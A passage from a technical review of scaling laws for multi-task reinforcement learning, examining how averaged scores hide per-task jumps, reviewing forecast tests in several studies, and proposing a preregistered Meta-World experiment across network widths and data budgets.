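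The Adaptive Agent is also not quite a multi-task agent in the usual sense, because the test measures how well it adapts to unfamiliar tasks. A larger network might improve adaptation without improving scores on the training tasks, or the reverse.

### Tasks, data and similarity

Total experience is the number of tasks, K, times the experience per task, so any experiment that changes K must also change total experience, experience per task, or both. The four main designs handle this differently.

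| Experiment | Tasks in training | Steps per task | Total steps | Network sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 10, 25, 50 | fixed | up to 5 times as many | several |
| BRC | 3, 6, 9 | fixed | up to 3 times as many | several |
| EZ-M | 1, 4, 9 | probably fixed | probably up to 9 times as many | one |
| Adaptive Agent | about the same from each pool | about the same | fixed | two |

The Meta-World, BRC and EZ-M experiments varied the number of tasks and the total data together. The Adaptive Agent's two pools of training tasks differed mainly in how similar the tasks were to one another, and the number of tasks the agent saw hardly changed.

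Task similarity probably changed in the other experiments too, but none of them controlled it. Every added Meta-World task used the same robot arm, and every added HumanoidBench task used the same humanoid. Going from three humanoid tasks to nine tasks might shift the curve of performance against network size quite differently if the six added tasks used other bodies or only required walking at other speeds.

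## Which tasks improve when the network grows

The average score across a suite of tasks can rise smoothly with network size even if no single task's score does. A curve fitted to that average depends partly on which tasks the researchers chose, so it may not predict the average for a different mix of tasks.

### How sudden jumps average into a smooth curve

In two hypothetical suites of ten tasks each, every task has a threshold size below which networks always fail and at or above which they always succeed. In the first suite, the thresholds double from one task to the next, from 1M to 512M parameters. In the second, five tasks have a threshold of 1M and five have a threshold of 64M.

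| Parameters | Average success, first suite | Average success, second suite |
|---|---|---|
| 1M | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 8M | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 32M | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 64M | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 512M | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first suite's average success rate rises by 0.1 with every doubling of network size, but this trend cannot continue indefinitely. A line fitted to networks of up to 128M parameters predicts the held-out score at 256M exactly, yet it also predicts an impossible success rate of 1.2 at 2 billion. On the second suite, a fit to networks of up to 32M predicts 0.5 at 64M, where the true score is 1.0.

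The smoothness of the first curve comes entirely from the spread of the thresholds. If s_i(N) is the success rate on task i, the average over K tasks is

S(N) = (1/K) Σ s_i(N)

When every s_i jumps from 0 to 1, S(N) is the share of tasks with a threshold of N or less. If S(N) also follows the saturating power law with S_max = 1, the share of unsolved tasks is a N^(−b). The exponent b then describes how difficulty is distributed across the suite, and there is no reason to expect another suite to have the same exponent.

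Real tasks are often partly solved, and a scaling law would be more likely to carry over to them if every task improved smoothly at a similar rate. An average success rate can't show whether this happens. MOORE's 72% on MT50 could come from 36 tasks that it always solves and 14 that it never does, or from 50 tasks that it solves 72% of the time. An average can also hide losses, because it stays the same if one task gains 0.3 and three others lose 0.1 each.

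### Task-level results in the online sweeps

Scores for each task at each size would show which description is more accurate, but they are hard to find. McLean and colleagues report results by width only as averages over MT10 and MT50, and their supplement has no task-by-task table. Some MT50 tasks evidently stayed unsolved, because the team used both "solved and unsolved tasks" to build its 25-task suite. The team doesn't name them, so readers can't tell which tasks gained from a wider network and which were already at the maximum score.

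*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* plots the average score on nine HumanoidBench tasks against critic size. Returns on these tasks can exceed the success level, so the average may rise partly because of gains on tasks the agent already solves. In the comparison with EZ-M, BRC fell short of the success level by a total of 1.8 points on some of the nine tasks and exceeded it by a total of 1.4 points on others. A larger critic could therefore raise the average substantially without the agent solving any new tasks.

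Obando-Ceron and colleagues publish learning curves for individual tasks. In their PPO experiment, they report two tasks separately at four network sizes, but each of those agents learned only one task, so the results give little evidence about which tasks gain when many share a network.

A larger decision transformer trained on weak play did better on half of the Atari games and worse on the other half, according to Kumar and colleagues' per-game scores.

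### Thirty tasks and five world models

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification*, tested five TD-MPC2 models, with 1 million to 317 million parameters, on 30 DeepMind Control tasks. They did not train these models, which Hansen and colleagues had released. They wanted to know how well each model predicts the effects of actions, and measured it as follows:

1. Draw a random action, carry it out in the simulator and record the next state.
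2. Mix that action with 127 decoys drawn from the same distribution.
3. Use the world model to predict the next state for each of the 128 actions, and score each action by how closely its prediction matches what really happened.
4. Convert the scores into probabilities, using a calibration fitted on separate data. If the real action gets probability p, record log(128p).

The average of these logarithms is the "evidence rate". It is 0 for pure guessing, which gives each action a probability of 1/128, and can't exceed log 128, or about 4.85.

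The team repeated the test with actions drawn uniformly from the whole range and with actions drawn near the choices of a trained agent. They also ran each model's planner for five episodes per task to measure its return, which has a maximum of 1,000. The table gives medians over the 30 tasks.

| Parameters | Evidence rate, uniform actions | Evidence rate, actions near a trained policy | Return |
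|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1.84 | 1.26 | 94 |
| 5M | 2.19 | 1.74 | 201 |
| 19M | 2.63 | 1.88 | 560 |
| 48M | 3.10 | 2.18 | 786 |
| 317M | 3.46 | 2.17 | 813 |

A rate of 1.84 corresponds to a probability of about 5% for the real action, and a rate of 3.46 to about 25%. Random guessing would give that action a probability of 0.8%.

The largest model had a higher evidence rate than the smallest in all 30 tasks, with either way of drawing actions. But the rate rose or held steady at every step through the five sizes in only 12 tasks with uniform actions and 19 with actions near the policy. Both counts are still far above chance, since five unrelated scores would fall in increasing order about once in 120 tries. With uniform actions, the medians rose at every step, even though the rate fell at least once in the other 18 tasks.

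Some of these reversals may be noise. Xu and colleagues tested one released model per size on 32 trajectories per task, so a dip may reflect an unlucky training run. Few tasks had probably hit a ceiling, because with uniform actions, a separate network that predicts the action from the states before and after it beat the largest world model in every task.

The evidence rate is also a poor substitute for return. An agent trained only on balancing a pole on a cart reached a return of 999, yet its world model had an evidence rate of 0.013 with uniformly random actions and 3.45 with actions near its own policy. Random actions presumably take the pole to states that a good agent never visits and so never learns to predict. A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. It used actions near the policy but made half of the steps in each trajectory random. On four pole tasks, this reduced the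 317-million-parameter model's evidence rate to 6% to 33% of its value without the random steps.

Across the five sizes, return and evidence rate were positively correlated in 27 of the 30 tasks with uniform actions. The median rank correlation was 0.6, which means that in about eight of the ten possible pairs of models, the one with the higher evidence rate also has the higher return. The paper gives medians and counts. The values for individual tasks are in supplementary data files, which should make it possible to plot return against size for each of the 30 tasks.

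The median return rose unevenly. It gained about 46 points per doubling between 1 million and 5 million parameters, then around 170 to 190 per doubling up to 48 million, and only 10 after that. In TD-MPC2's sweep on 80 tasks, the largest gain per doubling came at the first step. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a median and the second a mean, and each suite has its own set of trained models. Still, the same kind of agent produced differently shaped curves on the two suites, as one would expect if the shape depends on the mix of tasks.

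### The same sweep on four multi-agent suites

*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* provides better evidence on this point, testing the same range of model sizes on four suites. In each suite, a single model controls a whole team and learns from recordings of several tasks. The hardest suite, RWARE, simulates warehouse robots that fetch shelves. In the others, agents gather food together (LBF), join pairs of points on a grid without blocking each other (Connector) or fight simplified StarCraft battles (SMAX).

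On RWARE, the researchers trained models with 116,000 to 13 million parameters, using three random seeds. Scores rose consistently from the smallest model to 6.2 million parameters, on the eight training tasks and on 12 new ones. Earlier work on single tasks had found that the narrowest of these networks performed best. On the other three suites, scores rose up to a critical size, much smaller than on RWARE, and then levelled off. The researchers attribute this to the suites being easier.

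The recordings also differ between suites, which complicates the explanation. Those for LBF and Connector are mostly expert play, while those for RWARE are more varied. But a shortage of data can't explain the early plateau on SMAX, which has about 50 million recorded steps per task, more than any RWARE task has in any version of that dataset.

The easier suites also levelled off before the agents had mastered the new tasks. At the default model size, the best of three training methods averaged 0.80 on new LBF tasks, 0.85 on Connector and 0.89 on SMAX, where 1 is the best score of the agent that made the recordings. The paper's theory suggests one reason. Define the shortfall on a task as the gap between the best possible return and the model's return. Then

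shortfall on a new task ≤ shortfall on the nearest training task + 2Ld

Here d is the distance between the new task and the nearest training task, and L limits how fast any policy's return can change with distance. The bound comes from comparing the new task's best policy with the trained policy. Evaluating them on the nearest training task instead changes each one's return by at most Ld, which gives the 2Ld term. On that training task, the new task's best policy can outperform the trained policy by at most the trained policy's shortfall. The published theorem uses the largest shortfall on any training task, but the proof needs only the shortfall on the nearest one.

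A larger network can reduce the first term but not the second. If the bound is reasonably tight, new tasks close to the training tasks should benefit most from size, while performance on distant ones should level off early. A higher training average would not help a new task whose nearest training task stayed unsolved. However, the bound is only an upper limit, and the researchers acknowledge that its smoothness assumption may fail when tasks change abruptly. For example, an RWARE episode ends at the first collision, so a policy that works for eight robots might fail completely with 32.

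The paper averages its results on network size over the tasks in each suite, so it doesn't show whether the new tasks most similar to the training tasks improved the most as the network grew.

### When the mean and the median disagree

*One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) builds on UniZero, an agent that plans with a learned world model. When one UniZero network learned eight Atari games together, it learned Pong steadily, but its Seaquest scores rose and then collapsed. The paper's new agent, ScaleZero, replaces parts of UniZero's network with a mixture of experts and uses a different image encoder. The table shows ScaleZero's scores on 26 Atari games, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level.

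| Agent | Parameters | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniZero, one agent per game | 44M each | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| UniZero, one agent for all games | 160M | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| ScaleZero, one agent for all games | 366M | 0.39 | 0.16 |

ScaleZero has a slightly higher mean score than the 26 single-game agents, but a lower median. Summed over the 26 games, the difference in means is about 0.26 points, which could come from a single game. Compared with the multi-task version of UniZero, ScaleZero raised the mean by 0.08 and left the median unchanged. The architecture changed as well, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that the mean can rise without a better result on a typical game.

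Pu and colleagues blame the lower median mainly on a few games that are hard to explore or have unusual mechanics, such as Private Eye. Those games can fully explain the drop only if the single-game agents did fairly well on them. With 26 games, the median is the average of the 13th and 14th scores, so failing a game that was already near the bottom doesn't affect it.

On 18 DeepMind Control tasks, the pattern is reversed. ScaleZero has a lower mean return than the single-task agents (770 against 787) but a higher median (887 against 875). In Pu and colleagues' table of individual scores, ScaleZero did worse on 11 of the 18 tasks, better on five and equally well on two, although they take the median as a sign of robust performance across most tasks. Some of these results are below.

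| Task | Single-task agent | ScaleZero |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot swing-up | 400 | 501 |
| Finger turn (hard) | 885 | 982 |
| Cart-pole balance (sparse reward) | 1000 | 1000 |
| Walker walk | 955 | 909 |
| Finger spin | 811 | 574 |

Finger spin alone accounts for three quarters of the difference in means. The median rose because hard finger turning, previously one of the two middle scores, moved up the ranking, and walker walk replaced it with a score of 909. ScaleZero nevertheless scores lower on walker walk than the agent trained only on that task.

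## Studies that fit a curve and check its forecast

None of the multi-task sweeps, including the one behind BRC's logarithmic curves, held out a network size to check a forecast. Researchers have tested forecasts for single-task agents and for language models. Their results give some idea of how accurate a forecast can be and what could go wrong with several tasks.

### Laws fitted at equal compute

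Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most complete test in October 2026. They used A2C, a simple actor-critic algorithm, on two games with randomly generated levels. Starpilot is a side-scrolling shooter, and Craftax is a survival game in which the agent fights enemies and descends through a series of floors. Each agent learned only one game.

They wanted to predict three things about an expensive training run: the best batch size and learning rate, the best network size, and the resulting performance. They measured compute in arithmetic operations and proceeded as follows:

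1. At budgets from 10^14 to 10^17 operations, they trained networks of four sizes with 49 combinations of batch size and learning rate, and fitted power laws to the best settings.
2. At five budgets from 10^15 to 10^17, they trained networks of several widths with the settings from step 1, using ten runs per width. All networks at a given budget used the same total compute.
3. At each budget, they fitted a parabola to performance against the logarithm of network size. Its peak gives the best size and the best performance for that budget.
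4. They fitted a power law to the five best sizes and a straight line to the five best performances, both as functions of compute.
5. They extended both fits to 10^18 operations and compared them with new runs at that budget.

The first step matters because the best settings change with the compute budget. In Starpilot, the best batch size grew as C^0.39, so ten times the compute called for a batch about 2.5 times as large. Keeping the batch size from the smallest runs would have lowered returns in the largest ones, and a researcher might have mistaken this for saturation. To check these laws, the team first fitted them without the runs at 10^17 operations. At that budget, the predicted settings gave a mean return of 32.0 in Starpilot, compared with 32.3 for the best settings tried. In Craftax they gave 63.5, compared with 64.8.

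The best network size for Starpilot grew as C^0.44, where C is training compute. With ten times the compute, the best network is therefore about 2.75 times as large and is trained on about 3.6 times as many frames. The exponent for Craftax was almost the same, at 0.43. Both are closer to the 0.5 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended for language models, which splits added compute evenly between network size and data, than to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73.

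"Size" here means operations per frame, not parameter count. The two can differ a lot in a convolutional network because it applies the same weights to many parts of an image. But when only the width changes, both grow roughly with the square of the width, so the exponent for parameters is probably similar.

### Elo scores for a single-player game

Zheng and colleagues measured performance by Elo score, the system that chess uses to rate players. Starpilot and Craftax have no opponent, so they compared the returns of different agents on the same 1,024 evaluation levels. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on a level wins that level, and a tie counts as half a win for each. They then fitted a model that gives every agent a score E, chosen so that the differences in score match the win rates as closely as possible. On the usual Elo scale,

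P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_j − E_i)/400))

Equal scores mean a win rate of 50%. A lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Only the difference between scores affects the win rate, so the team set the score of an agent that acts at random to 0.

Suppose agent A gets returns of 6, 12, 8 and 40 on four levels, and agent B gets 5, 11, 8 and 10. A wins three levels and ties one. Counting the tie as half a win, A has a win rate of 87.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 338 Elo points. If A had scored 11 instead of 40 on the last level, its mean return would drop from 16.5 to 9.25, but its win rate would stay the same.

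Elo probably extrapolated better than mean return because it depends only on which agent did better on each level, so uneven rewards distort it less. How much reward an agent gets for an improvement in skill depends on choices by the game's designers. In Starpilot, as *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* points out, an agent needs some ability to aim and dodge to reach a return of 5 or 10, but not much more to reach 15 or 20. Mean return can therefore rise quickly while skill rises slowly. In Craftax, a straight line in mean return did not fit even the runs that used less compute, and its forecast at 10^18 operations was far off.

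Elo has disadvantages too. A gain of 200 points can't be converted into a number of extra enemies destroyed, and scores from different groups of agents aren't comparable. Zheng and colleagues also rated the agents from all their runs together, so the held-out agents partly influenced the scores used for the fit. The effect is probably small, but a stricter test would first rate the agents trained with less compute.

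Elo would also be less useful on tasks that record only success or failure, as Meta-World's do. If one agent always succeeds and another succeeds half the time, they tie on half the episodes. If a tie counts as half a win, the better agent's win rate is 75%, a lead of only 191 Elo points. No agent could do better against that opponent, so on an easy task Elo would level off much as a success rate does.

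### The forecasts and the results

The table compares the forecasts with the results at 10 and 100 times the largest budget in the fit.

| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Error in best size at 10^18 operations | 31% too large | 3% too large |
| Elo at 10^18, forecast | 1151.5 | 2043.0 |
| Elo at 10^18, result | 1110.7 | 2087.5 |
| Elo at 10^19, forecast | 1392.5 | 2266.8 |
| Elo at 10^19, result | 1312.3 | 2185.9 |

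In Starpilot, a network of the predicted size scored only 8 points below the best result despite the error in the prediction, because performance changes little near the top of the parabola. In Craftax, the predicted size was off by only 3%, yet that network scored 25 points below the best result. Such a small difference in size is unlikely to lower the score by 25 points, so most of this gap is probably noise.

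At 10^19 operations, the team trained only the network size that the power law recommended. Both Elo forecasts were about 80 points too high. By the Elo formula, an agent as good as the forecast would have beaten the real agent on about 61% of levels (1 / (1 + 10^(−0.2))), compared with 50% if the forecast had been exact.

The 80-point error is equivalent to a factor of about 2.1 in compute, because the Starpilot line rises by 241 points for each tenfold increase. The agent scored what the line predicts for a little under half the compute it used. This is quite good for a forecast that reaches 100 times beyond the data.

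But both forecasts erred in the same direction, which may mean that the true curve is starting to flatten. Between 10^18 and 10^19 operations, agents of the recommended size gained 210 points in Starpilot, where the fitted line predicted 241. In Craftax they gained 123, a little more than half the predicted 224. The recommended network size or learning rate might instead have been wrong at 10^19 operations, and Zheng and colleagues tried no others there.

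The Craftax agent still set a record for the game, with a score of 54.0% against a previous best of 20.6%. It trained on 135 billion frames, while the previous record holder used 4 billion.

### A smaller network that overtakes a larger one

The trend in Craftax is smooth overall but reverses at low budgets. Zheng and colleagues compared two network sizes and found that the larger did better at 10^14 operations, the smaller at 3 × 10^14, and the larger again at 10^15.

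They suggest that the cause is the rules of the game. On most floors, the agent must defeat at least eight enemies to unlock the door to the next floor. On the first floor, the door to the dungeon below is always open but hard to reach, because it lies inside a mountain. Agents therefore learn to fight first. At around 3 × 10^14 operations, they learn to enter the dungeon, which is more rewarding, and stop fighting on the way there.

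An agent that replaces one skill with another doesn't need more capacity. At equal compute, the smaller network has also trained on more of the game, so it has the advantage during the replacement. The larger network presumably regains its lead because agents need both skills to get past the second floor.

In the agents' records, success at fighting falls as success at entering the dungeon rises. This fits the account but doesn't prove that the swap caused the reversal. Locking the first door until the agent has defeated eight enemies would test this. If the swap is the cause, the reversal should shrink or disappear.

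A researcher with only the Craftax runs at 10^14 and 3 × 10^14 operations would have concluded that the best network gets smaller as compute grows. Zheng and colleagues could leave 10^14 out of their fits because they had already seen this trend reverse at higher budgets. Nobody can tell whether it will reverse again above the highest budget tried so far. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law holds for every environment.

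### How learning one task can hold back another

Neither game is a multi-task suite, but the suggested cause of the reversal is relevant to multi-task training. Zheng and colleagues compare it to "ray interference", which *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) traces to two conditions. First, the agent's total reward has several components, which can be separate tasks, and learning about one makes the agent worse at another. Second, the agent learns from its own behaviour, so it learns slowly about anything it does badly.

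Their simplest example has two situations and two actions. Action 1 earns a reward in situation 1, and action 2 earns a reward in situation 2. The agent knows which situation it is in, but one of its weights makes the same action more likely in both. Let J₁ and J₂ be its probabilities of choosing correctly in the two situations. With very small learning steps, J₁ changes at the rate

2 J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁) J₂(1 − J₂)

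and J₂ follows the same formula with the two swapped. The first term comes from learning about situation 1, and the second is the damage from learning about situation 2.

Suppose J₁ is 0.1 and J₂ is 0.5. Then J₂ rises at a rate of about 0.10 while J₁ falls at about 0.006. The agent gets worse in situation 1 even though both situations count equally. It recovers once it has nearly mastered situation 2, but slowly, because it rarely picks the rewarded action in situation 1 and so has little to learn from. Its total score plateaus during this time.

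With supervised learning, where the agent sees the right answers, both probabilities would rise from the same starting point, and Schaul and colleagues show that the plateaus disappear. When an agent learns from its own behaviour and the two situations share no weights, it can still hit plateaus but is less likely to. With eight situations and eight actions, agents passed through more plateaus, and each took exponentially longer to escape than the one before.

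A multi-task agent's objective has the same form because it averages returns over K tasks. Task labels and equal practice on every task don't rule out the problem, since the agent in the example has both. If larger networks have less interference, some plateaus might be short enough to escape within the training budget only in networks above a certain size. The average score would then jump at that size, and a curve fitted to smaller networks would not predict the jump.

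The effect is probably weaker in the multi-task agents covered so far, for two reasons. First, most of them keep a replay buffer, so they can keep learning from old successes at a task they currently do badly, whereas A2C learns from recent experience. Second, the conflict in Craftax is partly about time. An agent that is fighting isn't looking for the dungeon, so even a network with unlimited capacity might fight less on the first floor. Tasks in a suite have separate episodes, so they compete for shared weights but not for time within an episode.

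### Intrinsic performance

Hilton, Tang and Schulman had found another way to handle uneven returns in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. They define an agent's "intrinsic performance" as the least compute needed to train any network in the same family to the same return. If reaching a return of 10 takes at least 10^15 operations, every agent with that return has an intrinsic performance of 10^15, however much compute its own training used.

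They trained agents on Starpilot and two similar games, on a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and on a simple task with handwritten digits. The results roughly followed

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

where I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of environment steps, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The best network size grew with compute, with exponents of about 0.40 to 0.65 on Starpilot and the similar games, 0.76 on Dota 2 and 0.66 to 0.80 on the digits. They warn against relying on the exact values, partly because they did not tune the learning-rate schedule for each budget.

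This equation uses parameter count directly, but it generally can't forecast the return of an agent better than any yet trained, a limit the paper acknowledges. Converting an intrinsic performance of 10^20 into a return requires knowing what return 10^20 operations can produce, which is what one wants to predict. The paper extrapolates the Starpilot curve to an infinitely wide network and predicts that it would need about half as many steps to match the largest trained network, but nobody can check that forecast directly.

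One of the games, CoinRun, has a more useful measure because each episode ends in success or failure. The ratio of failures to successes fell as a power law in intrinsic performance, with an exponent of 0.40 on the easy version and 0.48 on the hard one. On the easy version, a tenfold increase in intrinsic performance divides the ratio by about 2.5, which would raise a success rate of 80% to about 91%. The same measure might suit a single Meta-World task, but it is less promising for an average over many tasks, since a few unsolved tasks would stop the ratio from falling towards zero.

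The study also gives a reason to be careful with parameter counts. Widening and deepening a network gave much more similar laws when the team measured size in operations per forward pass rather than parameters. In the deepened networks, one layer that the team left out of its parameter count would have made up between 16% and 90% of the parameters, but at most 2% of the operations.

### Forecasts for value-based agents

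Two studies test forecasts of how much experience an agent needs to reach a given return. Each agent learns only one task, but it trains a critic on a replay buffer, as most of the multi-task agents do.

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, kept the network size fixed and varied σ, the number of updates per environment step. They fitted

D(σ) = D_min + (β/σ)^α

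where D is the number of steps needed and D_min is the experience that no number of extra updates can replace. Suppose D_min is 100,000 steps, α is 0.5, and the second term is 200,000 steps at one update per step. At four updates per step, the second term falls to 100,000. The agent then needs 200,000 steps instead of 300,000, but it makes 800,000 updates instead of 300,000. The law therefore describes a trade between data and compute.

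The study covers 12 tasks in three simulators. In one test, Rybkin and colleagues fit the curve without the two values of σ that needed the most data, or without the two that needed the most compute. In another, they left out the two largest combined budgets of data and compute. They conclude from plots that the forecasts extrapolate reliably. The study never varied network size, so it is evidence that agents with bootstrapped critics can be predictable, but it doesn't show whether the effect of size is predictable.

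Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, added a term for network size:

D(σ, N) = D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β

The experiments used BRO, BRC's single-task predecessor, on four humanoid tasks. The fit used critics up to 2048 units wide and up to eight updates per step. The held-out runs used critics 4096 units wide, or 16 updates per step. Averaged over the four tasks, the equation's error was 10.0% on the runs used to fit it, 14.9% on settings in between and 18.0% on the held-out settings beyond them.

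This seems to be the closest anyone has come to forecasting the effect of a held-out network size on control tasks. The average error of 18% is encouraging, but it combines wider critics with more frequent updates, so the error for width alone could be higher or lower. A forecast of no change could also come fairly close. If doubling the width cut the data requirement from 100 to 80, for example, that forecast would be wrong by only 25%.

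The forecast may also look more accurate than it is because Fu and colleagues left out the task on which it was most likely to fail. They tested the 4096-unit critic on three of the four tasks. They skipped the fourth, a humanoid learning to stand, because a critic of width 2048 had already done worse than one of width 1024 at low update rates. In their equation, a larger N always reduces the data requirement, so no choice of constants can reproduce that result.

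For 13 other tasks, they fitted the average data requirement of groups of six or seven. Each agent still learned only one task, so interference between tasks could not affect these averages, although fitting them looks more like a multi-task law.

They also found that small critics learn best from small batches and large critics from larger ones. They attribute this to small critics producing poor targets for themselves, which they fit more closely when the batch is large. At eight updates per step, the best batch size varied about 40-fold across critic sizes. Training with batches between a sixteenth and an eighth of the best size took 52% more data. A size sweep with one fixed batch size could therefore make large critics look less useful than they are. The finding that large critics learn best from larger batches supports part of Hansen and colleagues' conjecture that network size and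 batch size should grow together.

### Reinforcement learning of language models

Language-model developers use reinforcement learning to improve models that have already learned from text. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) kept model size fixed and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems solved as compute increased. They used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast its results up to 100,000, and the forecast matched closely. In a run that combined mathematics and programming, separate curves for the two subjects also extrapolated well. This is a kind of multi-task forecast, but it covers only two subjects. Predicting the second half of a run from the first is probably easier than predicting how a larger network will do.

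Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used parameter count as a variable. For a model with N parameters, they fitted a straight line to log error rate against log compute, with slope −k(N). They modelled k(N) as K_max / (1 + N₀/N), which rises with size towards an upper limit. Fitted to models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this formula accurately predicted k for a held-out model with 72 billion. It predicts how fast the larger model improves but not the level it starts from, so it can't fully forecast that model's score. The study also covers only mathematics.

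Two other studies suggest that a scaling law that covers many tasks needs to describe the tasks. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) tests forecasts for language-model agents that use software, at up to 16 times the compute used to fit the law. A law based only on the amount of training data had an average error of 0.171. Including the data's composition as well, such as the number of apps, cut the error to 0.029. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the reliability of forecasts varied with the mixture of training problems and with the subject of the test.

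### The missing forecast for a suite of control tasks

The table lists the main fits, with the number of tasks or subjects that each model learned.

| Study | Variable | Held out | Learned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | compute | 10 and 100 times the compute | 1 game |
| *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* | parameters and steps | nothing | 1 game or task |
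| Rybkin and colleagues | updates per step | extreme update rates, largest budgets | 1 task |
| Fu and colleagues | critic size and updates per step | widest critic, highest update rate | 1 task |
| Khatri and colleagues | compute | later part of the run | 1 or 2 subjects |
| Tan and colleagues | parameters, with compute or data | largest model | 1 subject |

No published study appears to have trained one agent online on a suite of distinct control tasks, fitted a curve to results from several network sizes, and checked the curve's forecast against a held-out size. The closest offline work is Springenberg and colleagues' scaling laws and a rough check that can be made using TD-MPC2's published scores, but neither involves exploration.

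A forecast for a suite of tasks could be more or less accurate than one for a single task. If the errors on ten tasks were independent and each about 18%, the error in their average would be about 6%. But errors that all tasks share would not cancel, and Zheng and colleagues' forecasts were too high by almost the same amount in both games. Training one agent on several tasks could also cause interference between them, which was not a factor in any of the single-task forecasts.

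## An experiment that would test a multi-task scaling law

Researchers could test such a forecast by extending McLean and colleagues' Meta-World experiments. The design below keeps their plain three-layer network, soft actor-critic and ten seeds per configuration. It adds a second data budget, a common set of test tasks, and a forecast that the researchers publish before training the largest agents.

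### The claim and the error that would refute it

Researchers can often find a smooth curve if they choose the equation, the score and the range of sizes after seeing the results. That curve may not predict new results, yet most of the 51 scaling papers surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) did not report validating their law in any meaningful way.

The researchers should therefore record their claim before training starts. They could claim, for example, that a saturating power law fitted to networks 256 to 2048 units wide will predict the success rate at width 4096 to within 5 percentage points, whether the agent trains on 10, 25 or 50 tasks.

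The forecast and the result both come from a limited number of runs, so the difference between them has a margin of error. The claim fails if the 95% interval for that difference lies entirely outside ±5 points in any suite, and passes if the interval lies entirely inside ±5 points in every suite. Any other outcome is inconclusive. With a margin of 6 points, for example, a forecast 12 points too high would refute the claim, but one 3 points too high would be inconclusive.

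### Tasks, sizes and budgets

The three suites should be nested, so that the 25-task suite contains all of MT10 and MT50 contains both. The experiment should then score every agent on the ten MT10 tasks. In *Meta-World+*, McLean and colleagues found that a plain agent's success rate fell as the suite grew from 10 to 25 to 50 tasks, and suggested that the network was too small. But they averaged that rate over a different set of tasks for each suite. They built the 25-task suite from 12 tasks that agents had solved in MT50 and 13 that they had not, so a lower score on that suite is to be expected.

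That recipe doesn't guarantee that the suite contains MT10, so the researchers should list the tasks by name, which the current version of Meta-World allows. The extra tasks could also happen to be unusually easy or unusually similar to the first ten. To reduce this risk, each of the ten seeds could get its own random draw of 15 extra tasks and keep it at every width.

The widths are 256, 512, 1024, 2048 and 4096. They give networks with 131,000 to 33.6 million hidden weights, evenly spaced in log N. Even spacing in N itself would put four of the five networks above 8 million weights, where the curve may already be flat, and leave only one smaller network to show how it rises.

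N should count only the hidden weights that all tasks share. If each task has its own output head with eight outputs, a 256-wide actor has about 20,000 output weights on MT10 and 102,000 on MT50. Counting them would give the same hidden layers a different N in each suite. Such choices can matter, since Li and colleagues found that leaving one group of parameters out of N substantially changed the law they fitted to an existing set of language models.

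Two data budgets would help separate the effect of the number of tasks from that of the amount of experience, which rose together in the original Meta-World comparison. In the first, every task gets 2 million steps, so the totals are 20, 50 and 100 million for 10, 25 and 50 tasks. In the second, every agent gets 20 million steps in total, which leaves 800,000 per task with 25 tasks and 400,000 with 50. The budgets are identical for 10 tasks, so the same MT10 runs can be used for both.

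At each width, comparing the two MT50 agents shows the effect of more experience on the same tasks. Comparing the 20-million-step MT50 agent with the MT10 agent shows the effect of more tasks at the same total number of environment steps, although each task gets fewer steps.

Differences in the number of updates could spoil these comparisons. If an agent makes one update after each round of one step per task, the MT50 agent makes 2 million updates under the first budget but only 400,000 under the second. It would be better to give every agent 2 million updates, each with the same number of samples per task. The MT50 agent would then reuse its experience five times as much under the smaller budget as under the larger one, and the researchers should report this ratio.

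### Tuning each size

Using one learning rate for all model sizes can distort the law, as with batch size in the single-task forecasts. Li and colleagues trained language models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters at a range of learning rates. The best rate was four times higher for the smallest models than for the largest. When they fitted the law using only the runs at a single rate, the result varied dramatically with the rate they picked.

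The safest approach is to tune the learning rate and batch size at every width, but this takes a lot of compute. Three learning rates, three batch sizes and three seeds make 27 runs per width and suite. Tuning just two widths in all three suites would take 162 runs and 9.2 billion steps, slightly more than the 8.5 billion in the first budget.

The researchers can fit a trend to the best settings at two tuned widths and use it to choose settings for the others. They can use Zheng and colleagues' method to prevent a lucky run from determining the trend: resample the seeds many times, record which settings perform best each time, and fit the trend to all of those settings.

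The size curve should use fresh runs of the winning setting, with new seeds, because the scores that won the selection are biased upward. If seeds vary with a standard deviation of 5 points and all nine settings are equally good, the best of the nine three-seed averages will still be about 4 points too high on average.

The settings for width 4096 should come from the trend, because a developer relying on the forecast would have to choose them that way. If the result falls short of the forecast, a few runs with other settings could show whether the curve or the settings were wrong.

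### Enlarging the critic alone

A further set of runs keeps the actor at width 256 and widens only the critics. In earlier tests on MT10, narrowing the actor to 200 units did no visible harm, so these agents may do as well as those with wide actors. If they do, N in the law should be the critic's parameter count.

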